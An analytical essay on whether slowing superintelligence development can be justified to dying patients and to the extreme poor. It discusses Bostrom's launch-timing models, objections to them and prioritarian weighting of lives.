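# Can slowing AI be justified to the people who are worst off?

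## Who would bear the cost of a delay

Slowing AI means adopting any policy that delays the arrival or use of the most capable AI systems. Most people who favour it want time to reduce the danger from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. They most fear that launching superintelligence will kill everyone, and the probability of that is the catastrophe risk.

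The AI systems that could be dangerous might also cure diseases and make poor countries richer, so slowing AI would delay those gains along with the danger. A patient with two years to live could ask anyone who wants AI slowed how they would justify the policy to him if it moved the cure for his illness from next year to five years from now. A parent in extreme poverty could ask the same on behalf of a child who may not reach the age of five, or about the years of economic growth that her country would miss.

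Some supporters of slowing AI take this concern seriously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but he still asks the industry to slow down. The World Bank also lends some support to the parent's question. Its *World Development Report 2026* calls AI a rare path to greater prosperity for developing economies, at a time when development progress is at its weakest in 75 years.

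### Who is dying, and who is poor

The World Health Organization (WHO), in *The top 10 causes of death* (2026), puts worldwide deaths in 2023 at 61 million, or about 167,000 a day. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), a regularly updated article, uses United Nations data and gives 63 million for 2025, or about 173,000 a day. The two figures cover different years and come from different estimates, but the gap between them does not affect the moral argument.

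Most of the leading causes of death worldwide are chronic diseases. In 2023, ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply, killed 9.5 million people. Stroke killed 6.8 million, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting blockage of the airways, killed 3.6 million. Other leading causes were lower respiratory infections such as pneumonia (2.7 million), dementia (2.1 million), diabetes (2.0 million) and lung cancer (1.8 million). In low-income countries, seven of the ten leading causes are communicable diseases, including malaria, tuberculosis and HIV. WHO also counts conditions of pregnancy, birth and malnutrition in this category.

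An estimated 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, 2.3 million of them newborns, according to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026), a news release on the UN's child mortality estimates. That is roughly one in twelve of all deaths worldwide. Complications of preterm birth caused 36% of the newborn deaths, and complications of labour and delivery caused another 21%. After the first month, malaria was the largest single cause of death. Sub-Saharan Africa had 58% of all deaths under five, and Southern Asia had 25%. Proven, low-cost measures could prevent most of these deaths. A child who dies of malaria this year probably needed a bednet or a clinic more than a scientific discovery, so it is not obvious that an earlier superintelligence would have saved her.

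The international line for extreme poverty is $3 per person per day, adjusted for price differences between countries. Mahler's *Extreme Poverty* (2026) explains that living below this line is associated with not meeting basic needs such as food and shelter. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) puts the number of people below the line in 2026 at 811 million, or one person in ten, a rate that has not changed since 2019. The UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* gives a slightly higher figure for the same year, 826 million.

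The parent has some historical evidence. About 2.3 billion people lived in extreme poverty in 1990, and the World Bank's *Poverty* overview credits the fall since then largely to broad-based growth in East and South Asia. If growth caused that fall, delaying growth harms people. The parent also can't count on things improving without faster growth, because the World Bank projects that at the past decade's growth rates, more people will be extremely poor in 2030 than today.

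These totals do not measure the harm a delay would do, because its effect on each person depends on when they would die. Suppose superintelligence would bring cures in 2030 and a policy moves that to 2035. Someone who dies in 2029 loses nothing. Someone who dies in 2032 of a disease the new medicine would have cured loses all the years they would otherwise have lived. Someone still alive in 2035 loses five years of better health or higher income, and gains whatever safety the delay provided. Most extremely poor people would live through a delay of a few years, but they would endure hardship that faster growth might have spared them. A poor child who dies during the delay is in the same position as the person who dies in 2032.

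About 61 million people die each year, according to the WHO. A one-year delay could cause at most that many deaths, and only if superintelligence would have stopped all death immediately. In every version of the argument, waiting is harmful because of background mortality, the rate at which people die each year from causes other than AI.

The worst off are those with the lowest well-being, but who they are depends on the period considered. A man of 85 with failing heart and lungs has had a long life but has bleak prospects. A healthy labourer of 25 who lives on $2 a day may be worse off than him now, but may well outlive him by forty years. An infant who dies in her first week has had less than either over her whole life. Moral theories that give priority to the worst off have to choose between the present, the years ahead and the whole life, and the choice affects whose interests get priority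 in an argument about delay.

### From a slower pace to a ban

Proposals to slow AI range from modest to drastic, and the people who would pay for them change along the way.

Under the slower pace Amodei wants, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and to let outside evaluators confirm that it is. Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, has also said that pacing does not mean stopping, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). A slowdown harms people who die, or stay poor, during the months or years by which it delays a benefit.

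A pause is a halt to developing or deploying frontier AI, the most capable systems at the time. A fixed moratorium is a pause with an end date. The open letter of March 2023 came close to proposing one when it asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, but "at least" left the end open. With a fixed end date, everyone knows in advance how long the wait will be. Around 30 million people die in any six months, whatever happens with AI, and only some of them could have a grievance against the moratorium.

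A conditional pause lasts until specified conditions are met. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. Nobody can tell a patient today when that will be. The pause might end soon enough to do her no harm, or it might outlast her and her children.

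An indefinite ban has neither an end date nor a stated test for ending it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a global ban. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes the treaty they propose as unlimited in duration, though he adds that they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. For people alive now, such a delay may differ little from a permanent ban. If it lasts more than a century, nearly all of them will be in the position of the dying patient, because they will die before the benefits arrive.

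### Four moral views

Four views in moral philosophy lead to different ways of answering the patient and the parent.

On the person-affecting view, an outcome matters only because of how it affects particular people, in this case those alive now. Extinction would be terrible on this view because it would kill eight billion people, and the absence of later generations would add nothing to the loss.

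Prioritarianism holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Ten extra years of life count for more if they go to someone who would otherwise die at 20 than to someone who would otherwise die at 80. The extra weight depends on how badly off the person is in absolute terms, so a prioritarian need not care about inequality in itself.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that whether an act is wrong depends on what people can justify to one another. An act is wrong if someone affected could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. A complaint is one person's objection to a principle, and its strength depends mainly on what that person stands to lose under it.

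Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are at least one of the main factors in what we should do now. If humanity survives, future people could vastly outnumber those alive today, so a small change in the chance of survival could matter more than a large change in present lives.

Some of these four views are compatible. The person-affecting view is about who counts, and prioritarianism is about how much a given benefit counts, so someone can hold both, and Bostrom combines them in part of his analysis. Longtermism conflicts directly with a person-affecting view limited to people alive now. Contractualism differs somewhat from the others in its method, because it starts from individual objections and doesn't add up good and bad.

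Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* illustrates that method with a question close to the patient's. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides bednets. The paper asks how someone who moved money from bednets to preventing human extinction could justify the move to a desperately poor person whose child may die as a result. It allows that an adequate answer may exist, but says it would be surprising if that answer were easy to give.

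### Adding people up, and judging risks

Aggregation means adding up the gains and losses of different people so that many small ones can outweigh a large one. Scanlon's standard test of it concerns Jones, a technician in a room that transmits the World Cup final. Jones is touching exposed wires and getting very painful shocks. Switching off the equipment would free him, but millions of viewers would miss ten minutes of the match. Anyone who aggregates without limit has to leave Jones on the wires if the audience is large enough. A contractualist compares his complaint with each viewer's, one at a time, finds that his is always far stronger, and switches the equipment off.

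Some philosophers hold a middle position called limited aggregation, which takes the number of people affected into account only when their individual losses are close enough in size. Rethink Priorities finds it plausible that preventing permanent paraplegia in some large number of people could outweigh saving one person's life, but that preventing any number of papercuts could not. Under limited aggregation, the case for delay therefore depends partly on whether the people who die waiting and the people who face a higher risk of catastrophe have comparable amounts to lose.

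That depends on whether we judge ex ante, by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or ex post, by how people fare in each possible outcome. Take a vaccine that protects ten million children from a dangerous disease and kills one child in a million. Ex ante, every child gains, including those the vaccine will kill, so no one has much of a complaint. Ex post, the programme will almost certainly have killed several children, each of whom has a strong complaint. Ex ante contractualism seems able to approve mass vaccination, which Rethink Priorities, following the philosopher Johann Frick, counts in its favour.

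A related distinction is between identified and statistical lives. Identified lives are those of known people in danger of dying, such as miners trapped underground. Statistical lives are those of people in a group who we expect will die, though we don't know which members they will be, such as the drivers a new crash barrier would save. Many people would spend far more to rescue one miner than to save one driver, and philosophers disagree about whether they are right to.

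The AI case fits this distinction awkwardly. A patient with a terminal diagnosis is plainly an identified person, but if a launch kills everyone, its victims are identified too, because they include all of us. Nobody knows whether that will happen. The vaccine's risks also fall on each child separately, so a few deaths are nearly certain and mass deaths are nearly impossible, whereas a launch that risks catastrophe would kill either everyone or no one.

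### The hundred-person example

The disagreement is easier to see in a hypothetical case where a hundred people have to choose between launching superintelligence now or in five years. Ten of them have an illness that will kill them in two years unless superintelligence provides a cure. The other ninety would survive the five years either way.

If they launch now, there is a 10% chance that all hundred die at once. Otherwise everyone, including the ten, lives 60 more good years. If they wait, the ten die before the launch. The launch then has a 4% chance of killing the other ninety, who otherwise live 60 years after it.

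| | Launch now | Launch in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the ten | 90% chance of 60 years, 10% chance of immediate death | Death in two years |
| Each of the ninety | 90% chance of 60 years, 10% chance of immediate death | 96% chance of 65 years, 4% chance of death after five years |
| Expected years for each of the ten | 54 | 2 |
| Expected years for each of the ninety | 54 | 62.6 |

The expected years are averages weighted by probability. Launching now gives everyone 0.9 × 60 = 54 expected years. Under a delay, each of the ninety gets five certain years before the launch and 0.96 × 60 = 57.6 expected years after it, for a total of 62.6. Compared with launching now, each of the ten loses 52 expected years by waiting, and each of the ninety gains 8.6.

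The picture looks rather different ex post. An immediate launch causes ten deaths on average, but the actual number will be either zero or a hundred. The 8.6 years are also an average, and none of the ninety will gain exactly that. If the immediate launch goes well, they would have gained at most five years by waiting, but if it goes badly, they have lost nearly everything.

All the numbers in the example are invented, including the two catastrophe risks, which are not forecasts. The example favors speed by assuming that superintelligence would cure the ten in time and that the cure would reach everyone. It favors delay by assuming that waiting five years would cut the risk by more than half. It leaves out poverty and everyone not yet born. It also overstates how many people would die during the wait. About 63 million people die each year in a population of 8.2 billion, which is a little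 under four in every hundred over five years, compared with ten in the example.

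## The case for speed from the interests of people alive now

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in detail that people alive now would be better off if superintelligence arrived fairly soon, even at a considerable risk of catastrophe. He counts only their interests, as the person-affecting view does, and works out which launch date would give them the most years of life. But in a reply to critics on the forum LessWrong, he said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be one component of a more plausible view.

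### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without the operation, she can expect to live a few more months, and her small daily risk of dying keeps adding up. The operation could kill her, but if it works, she gets many more years in better health. Bostrom prefers this comparison to the one people who want AI stopped often make, which is to Russian roulette, where a player could put the gun down and go on living.

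The patient could also postpone the operation. A more skilful surgeon may soon join the hospital, but the patient's heart may give out first. In the analogy, her disease stands for background mortality, the better surgeon for progress in AI safety, and her recovery for the medicine that superintelligence would make possible. Bostrom expects that medicine to include therapies that reverse ageing.

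Yudkowsky and Soares say everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody does. Decker goes further in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that extinction only changes the timing of deaths that would happen anyway. This argument proves too much, because a cure also only changes when someone dies. If the timing of deaths matters little, a patient with two years to live loses little by missing the cure. Decker could reply that superintelligence would abolish death, but even a 1,400-year life ends. Bostrom avoids the problem by counting years of life, and in his model the average person would lose 40 years if humanity went extinct tomorrow.

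The median age of the world's population is a little over 30, so in the surgery analogy most people are more like a healthy person with a family history of heart disease than a patient with months to live. That person has good reason to wait for the better surgeon. A launch would also expose everyone to the risk whether or not they consent, whereas the patient chooses for herself.

### Launching now or never

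Bostrom's first model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. He assumes that without it, people would live another 40 years on average, roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age. He also assumes that if the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to and stays at about 0.07%, the level for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. When the yearly risk is constant, average remaining life in years is 1 divided by that risk, so people would live about another 1,400 years on average.

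In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reported that number as 1,200 to 1,400 years. It also reported that Bostrom stressed the figure was hypothetical, had no clinical evidence behind it, and rested on the assumption that medicine could eliminate deaths from ageing.

Let x be the catastrophe risk. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Never launching gives the average person q₀/m₀ quality-weighted years. Launching gives (1 − x) · q₁/m₁, because with probability x everyone dies at once and gets nothing. Launching is therefore better when

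x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁)/(q₁ · m₀)

If life is equally good before and after, the right-hand side is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Someone who cared only about their expected years of life should then prefer a launch with a 96% chance of killing everyone to no launch ever. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It would rise to 67% if those 60 years were also twice as good.

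The 97% depends heavily on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. Suppose people discount later years at 3% a year, Bostrom's medium rate, simply because they come later. An average of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 undiscounted years, and an average of 40 is worth about 18. This lowers the threshold to 44%, which is still far more risk than most people would accept.

### How long to wait

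Launching AI is easier to justify when the only alternative is never launching it. Bostrom uses his second model to work out when to launch, assuming that safety research steadily lowers the risk of catastrophe from p₀ at a continuous rate r.

Consider someone deciding whether to wait a little longer when the risk stands at p. Waiting exposes them to m₀, the background risk of dying before the launch, and anyone who dies loses the (1 − p)/m₁ years that a launch would have given them on average. In return the catastrophe risk falls by r · p, which is worth r · p/m₁ years, and they also live through the waiting time itself. The gain and the loss balance when p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). Above that level it pays to wait, and below it, to launch. The time the risk takes to fall that far is

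t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. With m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, the balance point is 18.6%. If the risk is already below that, the best choice is to launch immediately. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is about eight months, and if it starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years.

Faster safety progress doesn't always mean a longer wait. At 90% a year, the best wait from a 50% risk is only 1.7 years, because the danger shrinks so quickly. At 1% a year there is no reason to wait at all from 50%, since people would die of other causes faster than the launch became safer. The long waits come from a very high initial risk combined with slow progress. From 95%, with progress of 1% a year, the formula gives 31 years. (The published table has 14.3, an error that a LessWrong commenter caught.)

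Most of the earlier models of this trade-off that Bostrom cites take an impersonal perspective, which also counts future generations. Binder's 2021 model compares the one-off risk of launching superintelligence with the background risk that humanity destroys itself some other way before the launch. In this model, it is best to launch once waiting another year would no longer reduce the launch risk by more than that year's background risk. If the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year and the launch risk falls by 10% a year, it is best to wait until the launch risk is about 1%. Bostrom's balance point is nearly twenty times higher, mostly because he uses the death rate of individuals instead of the extinction rate of the species.

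In a 2024 model, the economist Charles Jones asked how long a utilitarian planner should run AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom, the answer depended heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the risk worth taking rose greatly once AI could also reduce mortality. The chance of a much longer life is a better reason to risk one's life than extra income, which is a poor reason on its own.

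### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds three complications to the timing model. With safety progress at 10% a year, they change the results as follows.

| Assumptions | Launch once the risk falls to | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% | 15.1% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
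| Discounting, and life after launch twice as good | 24.7% | None | 6.7 years |
| Both of these, and risk aversion | About 18% to 21% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting future years favours waiting because it reduces the value of the centuries that a successful launch would add, but barely reduces the weight given to dying soon. If life after the launch would be much better, though, discounting also gives people a reason to want that life sooner. When it is twice as good and the initial risk is 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 3% shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 6.7.

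Better lives afterwards shorten the best wait only up to a point, because a better future is also a reason to make sure of reaching it. If life afterwards were ten times as good, the best wait from 50% would still be 4.1 years, and no improvement in quality could bring it below about 3.6.

Bostrom accounts for risk aversion by treating extra years as worth less to someone who already expects many. Few people would bet their lives on a coin toss that doubled their remaining years if it came up heads. This makes waiting more attractive, but with his settings it adds only a year or two to the wait. When he lets the pace of safety work vary over time, he favours fast development followed by a short pause before deployment.

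### How many people die during a delay

All these waiting times are based on a constant yearly risk of death of 1 in 40. That gives the right average remaining life, 40 years, but too many early deaths. It implies that about 2.5% of the people alive today, more than 200 million, will die in the next year. The real figure, on Bostrom's own count of 170,000 deaths a day, is about 0.76%. Most people alive now will die decades from now, when they are old, so the model makes the first year of a delay look more than three times as deadly as it would be.

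This matters a good deal for short delays. Replacing 2.5% with 0.76% lowers the balance point from 18.6% to about 6%. If the starting risk is 20%, the best wait increases from eight months to about 11 years.

Eleven years is probably too long to wait, because people alive today would age and their death rate would rise. If the rate reached 1% by the launch, the best wait would be between eight and nine years. In a reply to a commenter, Bostrom also mentions nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which could kill many people before superintelligence could prevent them. If such dangers added half a percentage point to the yearly risk of death, the best wait would fall from 11 years to about six and a half. None of these adjustments brings the best wait back down to eight months.

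The correction shows that a model of the average person should not treat that person as already seriously ill. It doesn't affect the 97% threshold, which depends only on the averages, and it doesn't help the patient with two years to live, whose own risk of death is far above 2.5%.

Bostrom accepts that it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, since most of them would still be alive. One commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence, although he concedes that it would change his results. Today's population is young enough that most people can already wait a decade at fairly low risk of dying, even without new medicine.

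The version of the paper on Bostrom's website says it "becomes clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. The LessWrong version says only that this is plausible, and the weaker wording fits the numbers better.

### Caring about what comes after

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments under Bostrom's paper that living people want things that a count of good years leaves out. They want their children to be happy, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand.

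Bostrom replied that old people might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but young people might want to hurry for their parents' sake. AI could also explain the world to people who find it baffling. He agreed that some people want humanity to continue, but said that this belonged in an analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction, which he had set aside. His reply doesn't answer the strongest part of the objection, which is that the wish for humanity to continue is a preference of people alive now, and no equally common wish counters it.

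Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pressed the point further by imagining that everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. He was confident that practically any politician would call this a catastrophe, yet nothing is wrong with it if only the welfare of existing people counts. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations, and often leave those generations in debt. Another commenter cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way.

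This evidence suggests that most people care only weakly about the far future, but even weak concern is enough to change the result. One commenter reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the catastrophe risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch for people who consider only themselves is after eight months, which gives them an average of about 1,120 more years of life. People who would accept 1,008 years could wait 11 years, which would reduce the risk at launch from nearly 19% to about 6%.

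Life expectancy changes slowly around its peak, so launching several years after the optimum shortens each person's very long expected life only slightly, while removing much of the danger to everyone who might come later. The real loss would be even smaller, since the commenter kept Bostrom's 2.5% death rate.

### A 97% chance of death, or the death of 97%

In a footnote, Bostrom says the catastrophe risk in his models could also stand for the share of people who die when superintelligence launches. A commenter illustrated the implication with a deal that would give 3% of humanity 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97%. In the go/no-go model, this deal is exactly as good as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone, because only the average counts. Nearly everyone would think the deal monstrous. The commenter added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should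 think the launch worse, because the 3% who survived the deal could rebuild.

Bostrom replied that he meant the 97% figure only as the highest risk at which launching still increases life expectancy, not as an acceptable level of risk. His later models add diminishing returns to extra years, which the first one leaves out. He also thought that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results were the same. The killing would also leave the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives, which some egalitarians would count against it.

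The first part of the reply is right about the 97%, but the difficulty returns at lower risks. The commenter worked out that with a 50% initial risk and safety progress of 5% a year, the basic timing model favours launching when the risk is still 32%. In the model, this is as good as a launch that is certain to kill 32% of humanity and give everyone else 1,400 years. To explain why the second launch would be worse, Bostrom has to appeal to something other than expected years, such as the wrong of killing or the unfairness of the result. Those considerations may also count against launching at a 32% risk, since people who launched knowing the odds would be doing more than letting technology take its course.

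Expected years could also mislead because Bostrom's models include only two outcomes after a launch, a long life or immediate death. One commenter suggested a third, in which a few powerful people control the AI and keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. If that life lasted as long as the long lives in the models, and each year of it were as bad as an ordinary year is good, each percentage point of this risk would count as much as two points of extinction risk.

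### Taking the gamble repeatedly

Some critics worry about what would happen if people adopted this reasoning as a general policy. If they refused to slow AI unless each year of delay cut the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point, they would in effect be accepting a 1% risk of extinction for each year saved. If humanity made that trade every year for a century, it would have a 63% chance of going extinct. Habryka says that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

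The argument about repetition is weaker than it looks, because a launch is meant to happen only once. People who survived it and expected to live 1,400 years would have little to gain from another such gamble and much more to lose, so the same reasoning would make them cautious. Habryka's version is a stronger objection to the go/no-go model. If success means 1,400 years of life and not trying means 40, any scheme with better than about a 3% chance of success passes the test. By that test, a medieval king who believed that an alchemist's experiment had a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years, and a 95% chance of killing them all, should have approved it.

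Another commenter had the opposite worry, that if only living people counted, the best launch date would always be three years away and the launch would never happen. That isn't so in Bostrom's timing model, because the risk falls as safety work continues. After one year of a three-year wait, two years remain. Bostrom does think the launch could be delayed forever in practice, because if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may find its own reasons to put it off.

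### The hundred people

In the hundred-person example, launching now gives the whole group an average of 54 years, and waiting gives about 56.5. Someone who adds up the interests of the people alive should therefore wait, even though the ten who are ill would die before the launch.

This holds only if waiting lowers the risk from 10% to below about 8.7%. If the risk after five years is q, the average for those who wait is 58.7 − 54q, which exceeds 54 only when q is below that threshold. In the example, the delay lowers the risk to 4%.

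The result reverses if success brings much longer lives. Suppose a successful launch gave everyone 1,400 years instead of 60. Launching now would then give an average of 1,260 years, and waiting five years would give about 1,214. Launching now gives the higher average if people would live more than about 130 years after a successful launch. Above that length, each person's chance of being alive after a successful launch matters more than the five years of waiting. That chance is 90% if they launch now and 86.4% if they wait, because only 90% live to see the later launch and 96% of those survive it.

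But the example has too many people dying during the wait. If four of the hundred died, which is close to what the world's actual death rate implies, the chance of being alive after a successful launch would be 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%, compared with 90% from launching now. If people died at that rate and the delay really did cut the risk from 10% to 4%, waiting would give the hundred more years of life on average, no matter how long superintelligence let people live.

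## Whether priority to the worse off favours speed or waiting

Adding up years of life favours waiting in the hundred-person example, although each of the ten who are ill loses far more than any of the ninety gains. A prioritarian would give more weight to the years of the ten, because they have so little time left. Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worse off makes the best launch date earlier. But this depends on how one measures who is worse off, and on whether one considers people's prospects or what finally happens to them.

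### Why a benefit can matter more

Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) is the best-known statement of prioritarianism. It starts from Thomas Nagel's example of a parent with one healthy child and one disabled child. The family can move to a city where the disabled child would get treatment, or to a suburb where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city, but Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child, and he called choosing the city an egalitarian decision.

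Parfit thought the urgency of helping people who are badly off might have nothing to do with equality. People at high altitudes find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, on this prioritarian view, a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is, whether or not anyone else is doing better. If superintelligence killed everyone, it would also end all inequality, so someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say that extinction would be good in that one respect. A prioritarian would see nothing good in extinction, because it would benefit nobody.

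In an article on health policy, Matthew Adler of Duke University sets out the formula. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the well-being of each person, the value of an outcome is

f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ)

where f always rises but rises more and more slowly. The square root is a simple function of this kind. If well-being is measured in years of life, ten more years for someone who would otherwise die at 20 add √30 − √20, or about 1.0. Ten more years for someone who would otherwise die at 80 add only √90 − √80, or about 0.54.

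Prioritarianism doesn't require the square root. A function that flattens faster gives more priority to the worse off, and at the extreme their priority is absolute. Adler rejects absolute priority because it would justify taking a great deal from a better-off person to give a worse-off person almost nothing, as long as the better-off person still ended up above the other's starting level. Ordinary prioritarians let a large enough benefit to the better off outweigh a small one to the worse off, so they can't decide whether to delay by considering only the ten.

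Priority is also different from the idea that extra years do less good to someone who already expects many. In Bostrom's example, a poor person usually gets more out of a hundred-dollar bill than a rich one, which is a reason to give it to her even if everyone's benefits count equally. If the rich person had run out of cash and needed a taxi home, so that the money would do him just as much good, a prioritarian would still rather the poor person had it. The risk aversion in Bostrom's timing models is about how much good extra years do for the person who gets them, and moral priority is added to that. Taking the square root of years can represent either one, and leaving it unclear which is meant could lead to counting one of them twice. Here it represents priority, and every year is assumed to do a person equal good.

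### Who has less to lose

Bostrom argues that people who are sick, poor or miserable have less to lose from an AI launch that might kill them, and more to gain if it succeeds. The sick and the old also can't wait for better odds. Out of self-interest, they should all want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. If their interests get extra weight, the best date overall moves earlier.

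One objection is that people in poor countries are younger on average, so they have more time to wait. Bostrom replies that life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years longer in the richest countries than in the poorest. He says the gap narrows but does not close when one compares the years people have left.

That reply is doubtful. Bostrom's own rough estimate of the years people have left is life expectancy minus median age. This gives 42 years in a country with a life expectancy of 60 and a median age of 18, and 35 years in one with a life expectancy of 84 and a median age of 49. These figures are close to those of the youngest poor countries and the oldest rich ones. Poor people may well have more time to wait than rich people, though their lives are harder while they wait.

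The argument that the worst off have less to lose is also weaker for a prioritarian than for someone who adds up well-being. If a poor person's life contains less well-being, a catastrophe takes less from her, but a prioritarian gives more weight to what she loses. In *Fair innings?*, Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2021) used American survival rates and incomes to calculate the value of reducing different people's risk of dying. In their model, a year of life brings a richer person more well-being, so simply adding up well-being puts a higher value on keeping the rich alive. With a moderate degree of priority to the worse off, income makes no difference to that value.

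On that setting, exposing a poor person to a catastrophe is as bad as exposing a rich one. But the poor person has more to gain from a successful launch, provided the new wealth reaches her.

### Four ways of counting a lifetime

Bostrom also asks how the length of a person's life should affect how well off we take them to be. He considers four answers.

If we count only the years people have left, the old are worse off than the young. They also have more reason to want an early launch, so priority to the worse off favours speed.

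If we count the years people have already lived, the young are worse off, and they are better able to wait. Bostrom thinks this is the wrong way to count. He imagines a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill each of them at 30. A single available dose of a therapy would let one of them live to 50. It seems implausible that the ten-year-old has a stronger claim to it just because he has lived fewer years so far.

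Counting total years avoids this problem, because both would live to 30 without the therapy. This count favours whoever would have the shortest life if superintelligence never came. Bostrom thinks that in rich countries these are people now aged around 80, because the young can expect decades of medical progress. So this count also favours speed there. In poor countries the effect is unclear, because many newborns die early while adults who have survived childhood may live fairly long. If a medical breakthrough were going to extend lives greatly in, say, thirty years even without superintelligence, the people who would die before it would be much worse off than everyone else, which would strengthen the case for speed.

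The last possibility is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little. This strongly favours waiting, because the centuries that superintelligence might add lose most of their value, though a better quality of life would still count. The young get priority because they have not yet reached that age, and they would lose the most from a failed launch. Extra years would add little for the old, who also have little left to lose.

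Here Bostrom ranks people by the lives they would have without superintelligence, but the formula applies to the lives they end up with. A five-year-old girl who can expect to live to 85 is better off by default than a man of about 80 who will die at 82. If a launch goes wrong tomorrow and kills them both, however, she will have had five years of life and he will have had about 80. Her death then counts as one of the worst outcomes anyone could have, however good her prospects had been. This is the main prioritarian reason for waiting, and it applies even if one rejects the full cup.

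### A fair innings

Bostrom rejects the "full cup" view that 70 years of life are enough. He suspects they seem enough only because old age now tends to bring illness, loneliness and a bleak future. If people could be young and healthy again, with friends and family who would also live on, he sees no reason why more years should stop being valuable. Even now, many old people want to go on living. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

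This is a good answer to anyone who thinks life after 70 is worth little, but the older "fair innings" argument doesn't depend on that. The philosopher John Harris argued in 1985 that everyone should have an equal chance of reaching some threshold age. Those who reach it "have received their entitlement", and their later years are a bonus that society may withdraw if necessary to help others reach it. The health economist Alan Williams, in *Intergenerational Equity* (1997), described the feeling behind this, that anyone who falls short of a normal span has been cheated and anyone who exceeds it is living on borrowed time. On this view, a woman of 80 may value next year as much as anyone and still have a weaker claim to it than a woman of 20.

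Bostrom points out in a footnote that a fair innings is comparative. If people normally lived to 500, the fair share would presumably rise to match. This makes the idea hard to apply to superintelligence, because a launch might change the normal lifespan. A man who dies at 80 during a delay has had a fair innings by today's standard, but by the standard of a world where people live for 1,400 years, he falls short by almost as much as a child who dies at the same time.

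Adler and colleagues get the same priority for the young without any threshold. In their example, a single dose of a drug would give ten more years to either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old. With the square root, treating the 20-year-old adds √30 − √20, or 1.0, and treating the 70-year-old adds √80 − √70, or 0.58. They prove that any standard prioritarian formula applied to whole lives gives priority to the younger of two people who differ only in age and stand to gain equally. Later years still count for something, at 70 or at 700, so Bostrom's objection to the full cup doesn't apply.

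One could still reply that a dying man's need is urgent however long he has lived. Parfit considered a choice between treating a painful illness that sometimes afflicts the rich and paying for sports grounds or seaside holidays for the poor. In his example, the treatment would do less good than the holidays, and the rich would have better lives overall either way. Some people would still treat the illness first. Parfit didn't think this absurd, but he set it aside because it gives priority to needs rather than to the people who are worse off. Someone who holds this view would probably count the years people have left, or look only at who is dying now.

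### Prospects and outcomes

The deaths of the young in a catastrophe count most heavily if one judges ex post. Prioritarians who judge ex ante work out each person's expected well-being, apply f to it, and add up the results. Those who judge ex post apply f to everyone's well-being in each possible outcome, add up the results, and then average over the outcomes. In symbols, with E for an average weighted by probability, the two scores are

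ex ante: f(E[w₁]) + … + f(E[wₙ])

ex post: E[f(w₁) + … + f(wₙ)]

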